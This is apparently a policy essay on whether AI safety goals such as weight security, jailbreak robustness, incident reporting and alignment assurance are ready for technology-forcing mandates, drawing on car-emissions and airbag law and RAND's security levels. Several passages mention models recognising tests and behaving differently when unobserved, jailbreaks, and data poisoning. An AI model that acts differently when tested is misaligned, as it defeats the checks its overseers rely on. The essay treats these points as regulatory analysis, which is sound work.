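# Which AI safety goals are ready for technology-forcing mandates

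## What a technology-forcing mandate is

A technology-forcing mandate legally requires an industry to reach, by a set date, a level of performance that it cannot reach with its current technology. The idea comes from environmental law, where legislators or regulators decide how clean a car or power station must be and by what year, and leave engineers to work out how. Whether lawmakers could regulate developers of advanced AI this way depends a good deal on which safety goal they pick.

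The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006), a US expert committee's study of vehicle rules, calls a standard technology-forcing if it sets an emissions limit and a deadline, and if companies could meet the limit only with technology that has worked at experimental or pilot scale but is not yet in wide commercial use. Equitable Growth (2016), a Washington research group, describes the practice without the pilot condition. In its account, Congress set emission levels for which no technology existed, and firms could invent a device or license one. Both definitions treat the mandate as a performance standard, which fixes the result and leaves the method open. They differ on how undeveloped the technology can be when lawmakers set the standard. This difference matters for AI because some safety goals have working prototypes and others barely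 have a research plan.

Most regulation is less ambitious and requires the best technology already available. In the 1950s Kenneth Hahn, a Los Angeles County supervisor, wanted emissions-control devices on every car sold in the county. The county's lawyers blocked him, arguing that any such rule would be void until a satisfactory device was "perfected and available on the market", according to the National Research Council. European regulators long followed much the same principle with cars, requiring a new control only after it had succeeded in the United States.

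On paper, a best-available rule can look just like a technology-forcing one. Under the US Clean Water Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) picks a model technology for an industry, works out what it achieves, and turns that figure into a numerical limit that factories may meet however they like. Regulators base a best-available limit on what existing equipment can do, whereas they base a technology-forcing limit on the protection the public needs. Some rules fall in between, such as the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, which told the EPA to require the greatest reduction in emissions achievable by means it could reasonably expect to be available when the rule took effect. This amounts to forcing technology based on a forecast.

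The other alternative is a process duty, which requires companies to take specific steps, such as writing a safety plan or commissioning an audit. A company that takes every step has complied, even if its product is no safer. Lawmakers tend to resort to process duties when they can't specify or agree on a result to require.

Suppose a legislature worries about thieves stealing an AI model. A technology-forcing mandate would name an attacker, perhaps a foreign intelligence service with a large budget, and set a year by which developers must be able to keep that attacker out, even if none of them can do so now. A best-available rule would instead require every developer to adopt the protections that the most secure developer already uses. A process duty would require each developer to write a security plan and follow it.

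The standard example is the US Clean Air Act of 1970. Congress required a 90% cut in carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons from new cars by the 1975 model year, against 1970 levels, and a 90% cut in nitrogen oxides by the 1976 model year, against 1971 levels. (These dates are from MECA's *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, a history by the trade association of emissions-control manufacturers; the National Research Council gives 1975 for all three pollutants.) In 1970 it was unclear how carmakers would meet these limits, and Senator Edmund Muskie, the chief Senate sponsor, accepted that the law might ask industry for "what seems to be impossible at the present time". The EPA's *Decision of the Administrator* (1973) records that five manufacturers, including General Motors, Ford and Chrysler, applied to suspend the 1975 limits, and the deadline was postponed.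 No new car of model year 1974 had a catalytic converter, but about four in five had one a year later. In 1981 carmakers introduced the three-way catalyst, which also removes nitrogen oxides. The effect on car buyers seems to have been smaller than the industry feared. A California Air Resources Board report found that prices did not reflect the full cost of the new equipment and that the rules had only a minor effect on total sales.

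One success doesn't show that technology-forcing mandates will work elsewhere. Regulators in the 1970s could measure a car's emissions on a test bench and had the authority to do so. An AI safety goal likewise needs a measure, a plausible engineering path, and somebody able to check the result.

### The four goals to be sorted

Weight security means protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Whoever copies the weights has the model, without the developer's restrictions on its use. RAND, a US research organisation, has graded protection from SL1 to SL5 by the strength of the attacker it should stop, so a mandate could in principle require a particular level by a particular year.

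Safeguard robustness is how well a deployed model's safeguards keep it from helping with dangerous requests, such as requests for instructions to make a biological weapon. Developers worry most about the universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets past the safeguards across a whole class of forbidden requests. A robustness mandate would have to specify how much skilled effort the safeguards must withstand.

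Incident reporting means telling a public authority, within a fixed time, that something has gone seriously wrong. Developers can already write reports, so a deadline alone pushes them to organise better more than to invent anything. A rule that also required them to detect incidents they now miss would be more demanding.

Alignment assurance is justified confidence that a model will pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is testing it. The last condition is the main difficulty, because models can sometimes recognise a test, and good behaviour in that test is then weaker evidence of how they behave elsewhere.

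### What the AI laws require now

Four laws matter most for these goals: the European Union's AI Act and statutes in California, New York and Illinois. The AI Act reaches furthest. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that the Act places basic documentation and copyright duties on general-purpose models trained with at least 10²³ computing operations. Heavier duties apply at 10²⁵ operations, or when the EU's AI Office designates a smaller model as a systemic risk. These duties have applied since August 2025. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025), though CSIS puts the start in January 2027, when the state's first annual summary of incidents is due. The amended final version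 of New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315, signed on July 6, 2026, also takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). Under the statute, developers register with the state from 2027, but the annual audits and the duty to publish and follow a safety framework start only in January 2028 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

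The three state laws define their scope in almost the same words. They apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and they reserve their main duties for "large frontier developers" with annual revenue above $500 million. Very few companies qualify. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10²⁶ operations in May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. It counted around fifteen more between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, which would fall under the EU's heavier duties. The actual number above the state threshold is probably higher, because the state laws also count computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which outsiders can seldom see.

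None of the four laws sets a performance level beyond current practice. SB 53, for example, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws. These subjects include the cybersecurity of unreleased model weights and the developer's own thresholds for deciding when a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It sets no minimum level of security and no test that safeguards must pass. The numerical requirements a developer can violate are deadlines, mainly for reporting incidents and publishing changes to the framework.

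New York and Illinois use the same ten subjects. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a description "in detail" and creates an office that can write rules, but the only new requirements it mentions for that office to consider are further reporting and publication. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, judges the three laws very similar in substance apart from Illinois's audits. The auditors check compliance with the framework section, including whether the developer has followed its own document. In Europe, the heavier tier includes duties to evaluate models, assess and mitigate risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. CSIS describes these four duties as broadly worded, with the detail left to a voluntary Code of Practice.

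The American laws are process duties, but they are unusual in that the developer writes the standard and the state can then sue it for breaking that standard. In California a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and in New York the maximum is $3 million for repeat violations. There is some evidence that companies fall short of what they publish. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, whose graders found the industry "fundamentally unprepared for its own stated goals". A developer that promised a level of security it had not yet reached would, in effect, have set itself a technology-forcing mandate. But it doesn't have to make such a promise, and if the promise proves too hard to keep, it can rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The penalties are also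 small. For the smallest company in the top tier, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

The legislators knew they were writing existing practice into law. California's findings, which New York largely copied, describe published frameworks as something the major developers had already adopted voluntarily, and present the law as a way to make disclosure consistent. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, went further and would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. An early version of RAISE would have barred developers from deploying high-risk models in New York. That ban came closer to requiring a result than any law now in force, but legislators removed it before the final text. CSIS compared nine frameworks, including bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and found that the heaviest proposals failed while the ones that mirrored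 industry practice became law. It suggests that the final SB 53 had a "lock-in effect" on later bills. If that is right, the first law to set a performance level will have to break with a template that several legislatures have already settled on.

Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported on December 2 that there was still no comprehensive federal AI law. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, covers risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, and would stop states from adding substantive duties in those areas. On November 19 Trahan published an outline that would instead let stricter state laws stand, but the full text had not appeared when Broadband Breakfast published *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) on November 29. A federal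 law that overrides stricter state rules could keep states from trying technology-forcing mandates. The July wording may not cover every such mandate, however, because a state standard for weight security, for example, is not a transparency, auditing or reporting rule. Democrats take control of both houses in January, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, thought it unclear what form their AI legislation would take.

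A legislature that wanted to go further would have to decide which of the four goals to start with, since some are further along than others. The argument for starting with the goals that are ready is that regulators would gain experience they could apply to the harder ones, by hiring testers, settling what counts as a pass and getting through their first lawsuits. The argument against is that the public, and perhaps the regulators too, would treat passing the measurable goals as proof that the whole system is safe. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he similarly warned that a law aimed only at the largest models could create "a false sense of security about controlling this fast-moving technology". He was concerned about small models that the law would miss, but the same objection applies to a developer that can prove its weights are secure against theft and can't show how its model will behave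 when unmonitored.

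## What a goal must have before a mandate can force it

*Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972) is a good starting point for judging whether an AI safety goal is ready for a mandate, because the Sixth Circuit, a US appeals court, dealt separately with whether the required technology existed and whether the test for it worked. Several carmakers had asked the court to strike down a rule that would in effect have made them fit airbags, which they said were not ready. The court held that the government could require technology that did not yet exist, but it sent the rule back because the crash-test dummy in the rule gave inconsistent results.

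### The crash-test dummy

Under a 1966 law, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) could set minimum performance standards for new cars. Each standard had to be practicable, meet the need for safety and "be stated in objective terms". NHTSA used this power to write Standard 208, which required that, by August 15, 1975, every new car protect its occupants in a crash without their doing anything, because only 20 to 30% of people wore lap belts and 1 to 5% wore lap and shoulder belts together. The rule never named airbags, though the carmakers argued that nothing else could meet it. A car passed if its dummies recorded forces below set limits in several crashes, including one into a fixed barrier at 30 miles per hour. The dummy's chest, for example, could not decelerate at more than 60 g except for very brief peaks.

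The court ruled that NHTSA could require more than the devices carmakers could already install, rejecting the argument made by Chrysler, Ford and the other companies. A House committee had turned down an industry proposal to tie safety standards to the manufacturers' own pace of innovation. The judges reasoned that if regulators could only require existing devices, the industry would go on deciding how fast cars became safer, as it had before 1966. But the court also said that NHTSA could not demand the impossible or put a manufacturer out of business, and that if the technology was running late, the agency should consider extending the deadline, changing the standard or dropping it.

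All three judges agreed on that much, but they split two to one over the dummy. Writing for the majority, Judge John Peck defined "objective" by three requirements. A compliance test had to produce identical results whenever the conditions were exactly duplicated, use a rational procedure that could show decisively whether a car complied, and base the verdict on instrument readings rather than anyone's opinion.

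The dummy failed this definition in at least three ways. Its specification allowed any neck from very stiff to very flexible, and the neck's stiffness changed the forces on the head. Two dummies that both met the specification could have chests different enough to record very different decelerations. The head specification was also loose enough that the instrument inside could give different readings in different dummies. NHTSA had borrowed the specification from the Society of Automotive Engineers, whose dummy subcommittee described it as a guide for building a research tool.

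NHTSA admitted that the specification was incomplete but said it was the best available. It also promised not to act on a failed government test if the manufacturer's own test had shown a pass and the difference came from the dummies. The court called this assurance "illusory", since officials would have to judge what had caused the difference. The majority concluded that the government could require companies to invent a safety device, but not to invent the instrument for measuring it at the same time. It struck the paragraph specifying the dummy and told NHTSA to delay the deadline until a reasonable time after it had issued a proper specification.

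Judge William Miller dissented on this point. He thought "objective" just meant measurable, and that the law applied the word to the safety standard (the limits on force), not to the equipment for checking it. He saw no reason an agency that could make industry develop airbags could not also make it help develop the dummy. He argued that testing methods improve as the technology requires, so waiting for a finished test "puts the cart before the horse". He also pointed out that one part of the standard, which required dummies to stay inside a rolling car, could be checked by eye and would fail the majority's definition for that reason alone.

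Miller accepted that NHTSA had to give carmakers the complete test specification a reasonable time before the deadline. He and Peck disagreed only over whether a standard could bind the industry while the test was still unfinished. For AI, a legislature following Peck would have to wait for a finished test before it set a required result, while one following Miller could set the result now and have developers and regulators build the test before the deadline.

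The ruling had a large effect at first. In *Ford Motor Company v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1973), the same court, the Sixth Circuit, said the ruling had indefinitely postponed every option open to carmakers after August 1973 except a seat belt with an interlock that stopped the engine from starting until the people in front had buckled up. The dummy-based limits no longer applied to that option either, and the belts only had to meet an older standard covering such things as the strength and width of the webbing.

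NHTSA then fixed the dummy quickly. It proposed a new one, the Hybrid II, in April 1973 and made it final in August, eight months after the ruling, according to Albaum (2005) in *Safety Sells*, a history of airbag regulation by a former insurance executive who doesn't claim to be neutral. General Motors and Alderson Research Laboratories had developed the dummy. So Peck was right that the rule needed a better instrument, and Miller was right that industry could help build one. But Albaum also reports that NHTSA wrote the final version to meet all of GM's objections, which is a risk when a regulated company supplies the test.

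Fixing the test dummy didn't settle the dispute over airbags. In June 1973, while the new specification was still pending, GM's president wrote to Transportation Secretary Claude Brinegar asking him to defer the passive-restraint requirement indefinitely. He cited the missing specification, along with problems with rear seats and rollover tests. NHTSA issued another "final" rule in 1977 and later withdrew it, and a lasting rule came only in the 1980s. The missing test therefore explains months of a delay of more than a decade.

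### Six conditions for readiness

The case suggests several things to check before writing a mandate, and two later sources add to them. One is NHTSA's procedure for approving crash-test dummies. The other is *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, a group of lawyers and computer scientists mostly at Stanford. They ask whether an AI rule is technically feasible, meaning that engineers agree on how to implement it, and institutionally feasible, meaning that the government has the capacity to develop and enforce it.

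Their idea of technical feasibility needs adapting here. They count a goal as unachievable for now if it depends on technology that doesn't exist, and cite reliable watermarks for AI-written text as a disputed case. But a technology-forcing mandate is meant to bring about missing technology, so at the outset a regulator needs a way to tell whether the developer has succeeded and some reason to think success is possible.

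The test used below has six conditions: a repeatable measure, validity, resistance to gaming, an engineering path with enough lead time, an independent checker, and a level that regulators can raise. Resistance to gaming and the decision to combine the six into one test do not come from the court or from Guha and colleagues.

**A repeatable measure.** This condition comes from the Chrysler majority. Taken literally, "identical results" would rule out most measurements, and NHTSA accepts some variation. Rhule, Rhule and Donnelly, in *The Process of Evaluation and Documentation of Crash Test Dummies*, a paper by NHTSA staff, distinguish repeatability (one dummy gives similar readings in repeated tests) from reproducibility (different dummies give similar readings). They measure both with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the readings divided by their mean. NHTSA rates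 variation up to 5% as excellent and above 10% as unacceptable. In one evaluation, the staff ran each certification test five times on each of two side-impact dummies, and the variation was excellent for nearly all the readings.

Language models typically choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce a safe answer once and a dangerous one later. A regulator can still measure the rate of dangerous answers. If a model fails with probability p on each independent trial, the coefficient of variation of the measured rate over n trials is √((1 − p)/(np)). For a model that fails 1% of the time, reducing the variation to NHTSA's 10% limit takes about 9,900 trials, and reducing it to 5% takes about 39,600. The limits for dummies need not apply to AI, but testing this model with a few hundred questions would give a far noisier result than NHTSA accepts from a dummy.

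The majority's third requirement, that results come from instrument readings rather than opinions, is harder to apply to AI, because judging whether a model's answer helps someone build a weapon often takes an expert. Peck was interpreting one word in a car safety law, so a legislature could avoid the problem by adopting Miller's broader definition. It would still want evidence that experts mostly agree when they judge the same answers.

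A repeatable measure also has to be maintained. NHTSA's *Anthropomorphic Test Devices; HIII 5th Percentile Female Test Dummy; Incorporation by Reference* (2025) concerns the crash-test dummy that represents a small woman. The dummy entered the regulations in 2000, but no manufacturer had since made a chest jacket for it that met the official specification.

A test can give the same result every time and still not be valid, because it measures the wrong thing. Rhule and colleagues give the example of a crash-test dummy whose ribs can move only 50 millimetres. If every impact pushes the ribs to that limit, the readings are identical no matter how hard the impacts were. Similarly, an AI test that every model passes doesn't measure how the models differ in safety.

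The carmakers in Chrysler also argued that the dummy was a poor predictor of human injury, but the court never ruled on this because it had already rejected the dummy as unrepeatable. NHTSA does assess how closely a dummy behaves like a human body, which it calls biofidelity, but Rhule and colleagues note that the regulation doesn't require it. The law is stricter about consistent readings than about realistic ones, probably because inconsistency is easier to prove in court.

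Airbags show why realism matters. The first dummy NHTSA approved after the ruling represented a man of average size, so tests with it couldn't reveal a danger to children. When passenger airbags became common, they injured and killed some children and small adults, as Albaum recounts. Engineers had known of the danger for decades. GM had sponsored experiments on out-of-position baboons by 1972, and its engineers had tested airbags with dummies the size of three-year-olds.

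Guha and colleagues raise a similar concern about AI and biological weapons. If much of the dangerous information is already available elsewhere, a rule aimed at language models may do little to reduce the danger, even if every developer complies. Models have become more capable since they gave this example in 2024, but a limit on how often a model answers forbidden questions is still only useful if those answers would make an attack more likely.

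**Resistance to gaming.** The loose neck specification in the Chrysler case would have let a carmaker choose a dummy that gave its cars better results, and NHTSA had promised to accept the company's result if the dummies explained why it differed from the agency's. In the best-known case of outright cheating, the EPA accused Volkswagen in 2015 of fitting diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and switched the full pollution controls on only during them. The test was repeatable and normally tracked pollution well, but it failed because the software could detect it.

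Less blatant gaming is harder to police. A developer could train a model on questions close to those in the official test, or submit a more cautious version than the one it sells. Keeping the questions secret and testing the product that customers use would help. But Peck wanted manufacturers to be able to run the official test themselves and know in advance that they would pass, which secret questions would make harder. A regulator could preserve much of that certainty by publishing the method and a set of practice questions while holding back the final ones.

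**An engineering path with a lead time.** When the court decided that Standard 208 was practicable, it looked at what companies were already doing. GM had announced plans to put passive protection in all its 1975 cars, one supplier claimed to have built a system that met every published specification, and Ford was supplying the insurer Allstate with 200 airbag cars for a trial. Because prototypes existed, the court could uphold the power to force technology without deciding how speculative a required technology could be, short of impossible.

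The lead time has to cover manufacturing as well as invention. GM told the government in August 1973 that mass production of airbags would need automated tools and at least 15 to 18 months of preparation, and by October it was asking for two years. The court's remedy also suggests that lead time should begin when the test is ready rather than when the agency writes the rule, because NHTSA had to allow a reasonable time after it issued the test specification.

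**A checker independent of the developer.** NHTSA checks carmakers' certifications by crashing cars itself. AI had no equivalent in 2024, when Guha and colleagues found no US agency well placed or funded to audit AI systems and warned that it is hard to keep outside auditors both independent and accurate. The checker also needs to control the test equipment. Before adopting a crash-test dummy, NHTSA requires its drawings to be public and free of proprietary claims. Yet for years, the agency ran its compliance tests for the small-woman dummy with whichever brand of dummy and jacket the carmaker had used to certify the car.

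**The goal needs a level that can be raised.** The 1966 law let NHTSA amend or revoke its standards, and the agency issued 24 notices on Standard 208 between 1969 and 1972. When carmakers complained that the standard kept changing, the Sixth Circuit replied that a standard could properly evolve this way, and that nearly all the changes had come from the companies' own requests. Most of those changes had loosened the requirements or given the industry more time, so the power to adjust a standard doesn't guarantee that it will get stricter. If lawmakers expect attackers to improve, they would need to schedule increases in the law, or at least make the regulator justify each relaxation.

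Even a mandate that meets all six conditions can fail politically. The seat-belt interlock used available technology, had a workable standard, and raised belt use. In an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety survey, 44% of drivers in cars with the interlock wore both lap and shoulder belts, compared with 8% in cars with only a buzzer and a light. But drivers hated it, and in August 1974 the House of Representatives voted 339 to 49 to forbid the requirement. Guha and colleagues deliberately leave political feasibility out of their analysis, and the readiness test also excludes it. The test can identify goals that would be workable as mandates, but not whether voters would tolerate those mandates.

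### How many clean tests are enough

Repeatability requires many more trials when failures are rare. Suppose again that a model fails with probability p on each independent trial. Its chance of getting through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate compatible with no failures in n trials at 95% confidence, which is about 3/n for small p because ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

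| Clean trials in a row | Failure rate ruled out, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 300 | above about 1% |
| 3,000 | above about 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | above about one in a million |

If a tester sees one failure, the bound rises to roughly 4.7/n, so the tester would need about 4.7 million trials to support the one-in-a-million claim.

Three million trials may be practical if a computer can both ask the questions and mark the answers. If an expert spends ten minutes on each answer, the marking alone takes 500,000 hours, or about 250 people working for a year. Even a failure rate of one in a million may not be a demanding target, because a model handling 100 million requests a day would still fail about 100 times a day.

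The formula also assumes independent trials that resemble real use. Asking 1,000 questions 3,000 times each produces three million answers but covers only 1,000 questions. For failures on questions nobody has tried yet, the relevant sample is closer to 1,000, and the bound is around 0.3%. The assumption is even less realistic for attackers, who search for an input that works and then reuse it. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, running more tests won't correct the error.

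A regulator could still set a numerical limit, either on the failure rate, at a level testers can detect, or on a measure of effort, such as how long a skilled team needs to break the safeguards. But it can't sensibly require a failure rate of at most one in a million and check it with a thousand questions, because a model a thousand times worse than the limit would still have roughly a 37% chance of a perfect score.

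### Rules, principles and required results

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) places AI requirements on a spectrum from specific rules, such as a duty to test every model for dangerous capabilities by a set protocol, to broad principles, such as a duty to make AI systems safe and secure. Rules give developers more certainty and are easier and cheaper to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit regulators who don't yet know what good practice looks like.

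Their framework asks two questions about each safety practice: how specific the requirement should be at most, and who should specify it. They apply it to nine practices:

- scaling up capabilities responsibly
- evaluating models and having testers attack them
- reporting and sharing information about models
- security controls, including for model weights
- a channel for reporting vulnerabilities
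- marking AI-generated material
- prioritising research on AI risks
- preventing and monitoring misuse
- controlling and auditing training data

The list includes weight security, safeguards against misuse and a form of reporting. It has no separate entry for alignment assurance, which is spread across model evaluation and risk research.

They recommend starting mostly with principles, though they think lawmakers could already write some requirements as rules. Regulators and third parties should watch closely how developers comply, governments should build expertise urgently, and the requirements should probably become more rule-like over time. They base this on seven assumptions, including that AI risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that many safety practices are still new, and that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed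 rules. They add that anyone who rejects the assumptions might prefer more rules from the start.

A technology-forcing mandate fits awkwardly on this spectrum because it specifies the result precisely but leaves the method open. Schuett and colleagues note that some scholars treat performance-based regulation as the same thing as principle-based regulation. They give car crash testing as an example of principles, with manufacturers meeting broad safety objectives instead of following specific test procedures. That description doesn't fit the American rules well. Standard 208 let carmakers choose their restraint, but it fixed the speed, the barrier and the permitted forces, and a court rejected it because it didn't specify the test dummy precisely enough.

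Regulators who don't know which safety practices work best have good reason to avoid prescribing them, but they can require a result and let developers choose how to achieve it. Not knowing the best practices is therefore a weaker argument for waiting. Regulators still have to know how to measure the result. Where they don't, the case for starting with principles and close supervision is strong.

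### Europe's missing standards

The European Union postponed some of its AI duties partly because the technical standards for them were not ready. These duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, and are separate from the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Most were due to start in August 2026. The European Commission had asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to turn the Act's broad requirements into technical standards that companies could follow, but they missed their 2025 deadline. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and the final law moved the start to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

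Missing standards were one cause of the delay, and the Commission's original proposal would have tied the start date to their availability, with a final cut-off. The Commission also blamed late guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities, which is a shortage of bodies to check compliance more than of measures. The delay was part of a wider package to reduce the cost of EU digital rules, so there would probably have been some pressure for it even if the standards had arrived on time.

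Legislators chose fixed dates over the Commission's proposal to tie the deadlines to the standards. In Chrysler, by contrast, the remedy made the deadline wait until the test was ready. Fixed dates put pressure on the standards bodies to finish, but if those bodies run late again, companies will have to comply without the detail that the delay was supposed to give them.

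## Protecting model weights from theft

Europe's standards bodies were late in turning the AI Act's duties into measures, but weight security has had a scale since RAND (2024) published *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report concentrates on weights because a thief who copies them avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (pieces of words).

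### Five levels of attacker

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It listed 38 ways to steal weights and scored how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker, each matched to a security level. It placed each defence at the lowest level whose attacker could plausibly use the method that the defence blocks. Each level also includes the defences of all lower levels.

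| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Hobbyists and untargeted attacks | Multi-factor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few copies on dedicated machines, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
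| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A fully isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

At SL3, a developer lets fewer people and programs access the weights. Staff use the model through software that makes copying it difficult, and elite outside testers who can see the system's design and code try to break in. At SL4, the developer builds the most important protections into hardware instead of relying on software. It also uses confidential computing, in which the chip shields data from the rest of the machine even while processing it. At SL5, the developer keeps the weights on a network with no outside connection, except when the model is serving users, and protects them as strictly as top-secret intelligence.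 RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

The hardware limit on outgoing data is the easiest of these controls to express as a number. Suppose a model's weights fill two terabytes and a physical device caps outgoing traffic at 10 kilobytes a second. A thief who controlled every computer inside would still need more than six years to send the weights over the network. At one megabyte a second, the theft would take 23 days. But 10 kilobytes a second is about 1,700 English words a second, far too little for a popular public service. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits, which some thought extremely useful and compatible with normal work and others thought ineffective and crippling.

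The experts mostly agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed only on details at SL3. Above SL3, they disagreed about the whole approach. Some believed the SL3 controls would stop every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A list of controls is a prediction about what will stop an attacker, so this disagreement makes an SL5 list a much weaker basis for a legal standard than an SL3 list.

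### The draft SL5 standard

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) made the first attempt to turn RAND's top security level into detailed requirements. They work with the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose 100-person technical track includes security engineers from AI developers. Version 0.1 of the standard is dated March 2026 and appeared in May. It is designed for an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion, backed by access that a state has built up over decades. It is written mainly for a developer that is close to fully automating its own AI research and whose models are worth more inside the company than as products.

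The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An overlay keeps the catalogue's wording, fills in its blanks and adds guidance. For example, the catalogue already includes controls for preventing data theft and for running theft tests at an interval the organisation chooses. Thiergart and colleagues add that hardware must cap the data leaving each "weight enclave", a sealed subnetwork for systems that use the weights directly. They let each developer set the cap and the test interval, and list what the cap should be as an open question.

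This first version covers only requirements that take years to prepare:

- **Facilities.** The draft adapts US rules for rooms that hold sensitive intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, shielding blocks stray radio signals, and people enter through interlocking double doors. Two people with the highest internal clearance must be present at all times.
- **Hardware.** AI chips must block the computer they sit in from reading sensitive memory, encrypt traffic between chips, and refuse unsigned code. Chip makers have to design these features in before manufacture. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host computer's processor for some of this protection, and commercial threat models leave out physical attacks.
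- **Staff.** Developers sort every job into one of five sensitivity levels and vet people accordingly, repeating the checks every 18 months at the bottom and every 13 months at the top.

The task force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch it on within six months of deciding to, but even that may be late. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page by IST, the think tank that runs the project, predicts that on the current path AI will be able to automate AI research before anyone achieves SL5.

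Thiergart and colleagues think government help "may ultimately be necessary" in several areas, although they don't claim that only government could fill the gaps. Private employers can vet staff using only records they can legally access, so adequate vetting may require classified contracts, information sharing or new legal powers. Only the government and its contractors can get the strongest network encryption devices, which the National Security Agency (NSA) certifies, and a US programme of trusted chip suppliers is similarly restricted. Accreditation is another gap, because the draft lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings. The task force lists as unresolved whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

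SL5 developers must also screen incoming data for material designed to corrupt or manipulate their models. No known method does this reliably against a sophisticated attacker, and government help would not solve the problem. The draft requires developers to isolate such data and fund research in the hope of a breakthrough.

### What developers and regulators say now

The public evidence on developers' current security is informal or comes from the companies themselves. In *Security*, a May 2025 conference talk, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 or moving into SL3. She thought a few might have started on SL4 and that some were much further behind. She presented this as her own impression, and it is now well over a year old.

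Published plans were less ambitious. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a 2025 proposal by Nevo, the RAND study's first author, noted that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. SL2 isn't meant to stop crime syndicates or insiders. OpenAI had committed to no specific security measures for comparably dangerous models. Both companies may have changed their plans since then.

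Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published more recent goals in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated on October 19, 2026. The company says it hopes and expects its weights to remain highly protected against most attackers, but it cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. It doesn't place itself on RAND's scale, and it withholds some details to avoid helping them. It aims to complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements by July 1, 2027. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic describes roadmap goals like this as "not hard commitments", though it promises to grade itself on them publicly.

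Anthropic has also tried working under conditions closer to SL5. Its *Previous goals*, an archive of past targets, records that the company postponed an initial study of the costs and timelines of "extreme security" from May 15 to September 30, 2026, so staff could concentrate on general hardening. In May, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototype isolated environments and was running workloads in them to measure the lost productivity. It now plans to run some models in isolated environments soon. Anthropic seems more optimistic about isolation than it was in May, but the prototypes lack matching physical security and are still far from SL5.

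No law in force sets a minimum level of weight security. The US state laws described earlier require developers to explain how they protect unreleased weights and then follow that explanation. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice asks signatories to set a security goal naming the attackers they intend to stop, including outside non-state attackers and insiders. That is close to SL3's list of attackers, but developers still decide much of what they must do to meet the goal.

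Two newer documents don't fill this gap. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of policy recommendations, would classify the theft of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident, but that classification applies only after the theft. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's alert, describes SP 800-239, NIST's draft guidance on AI data centres, which analyses threats and security gaps and proposes basic protections. The draft could become a useful reference for a mandate, but NIST guidance doesn't bind private companies by itself.

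### Checking controls and checking outcomes

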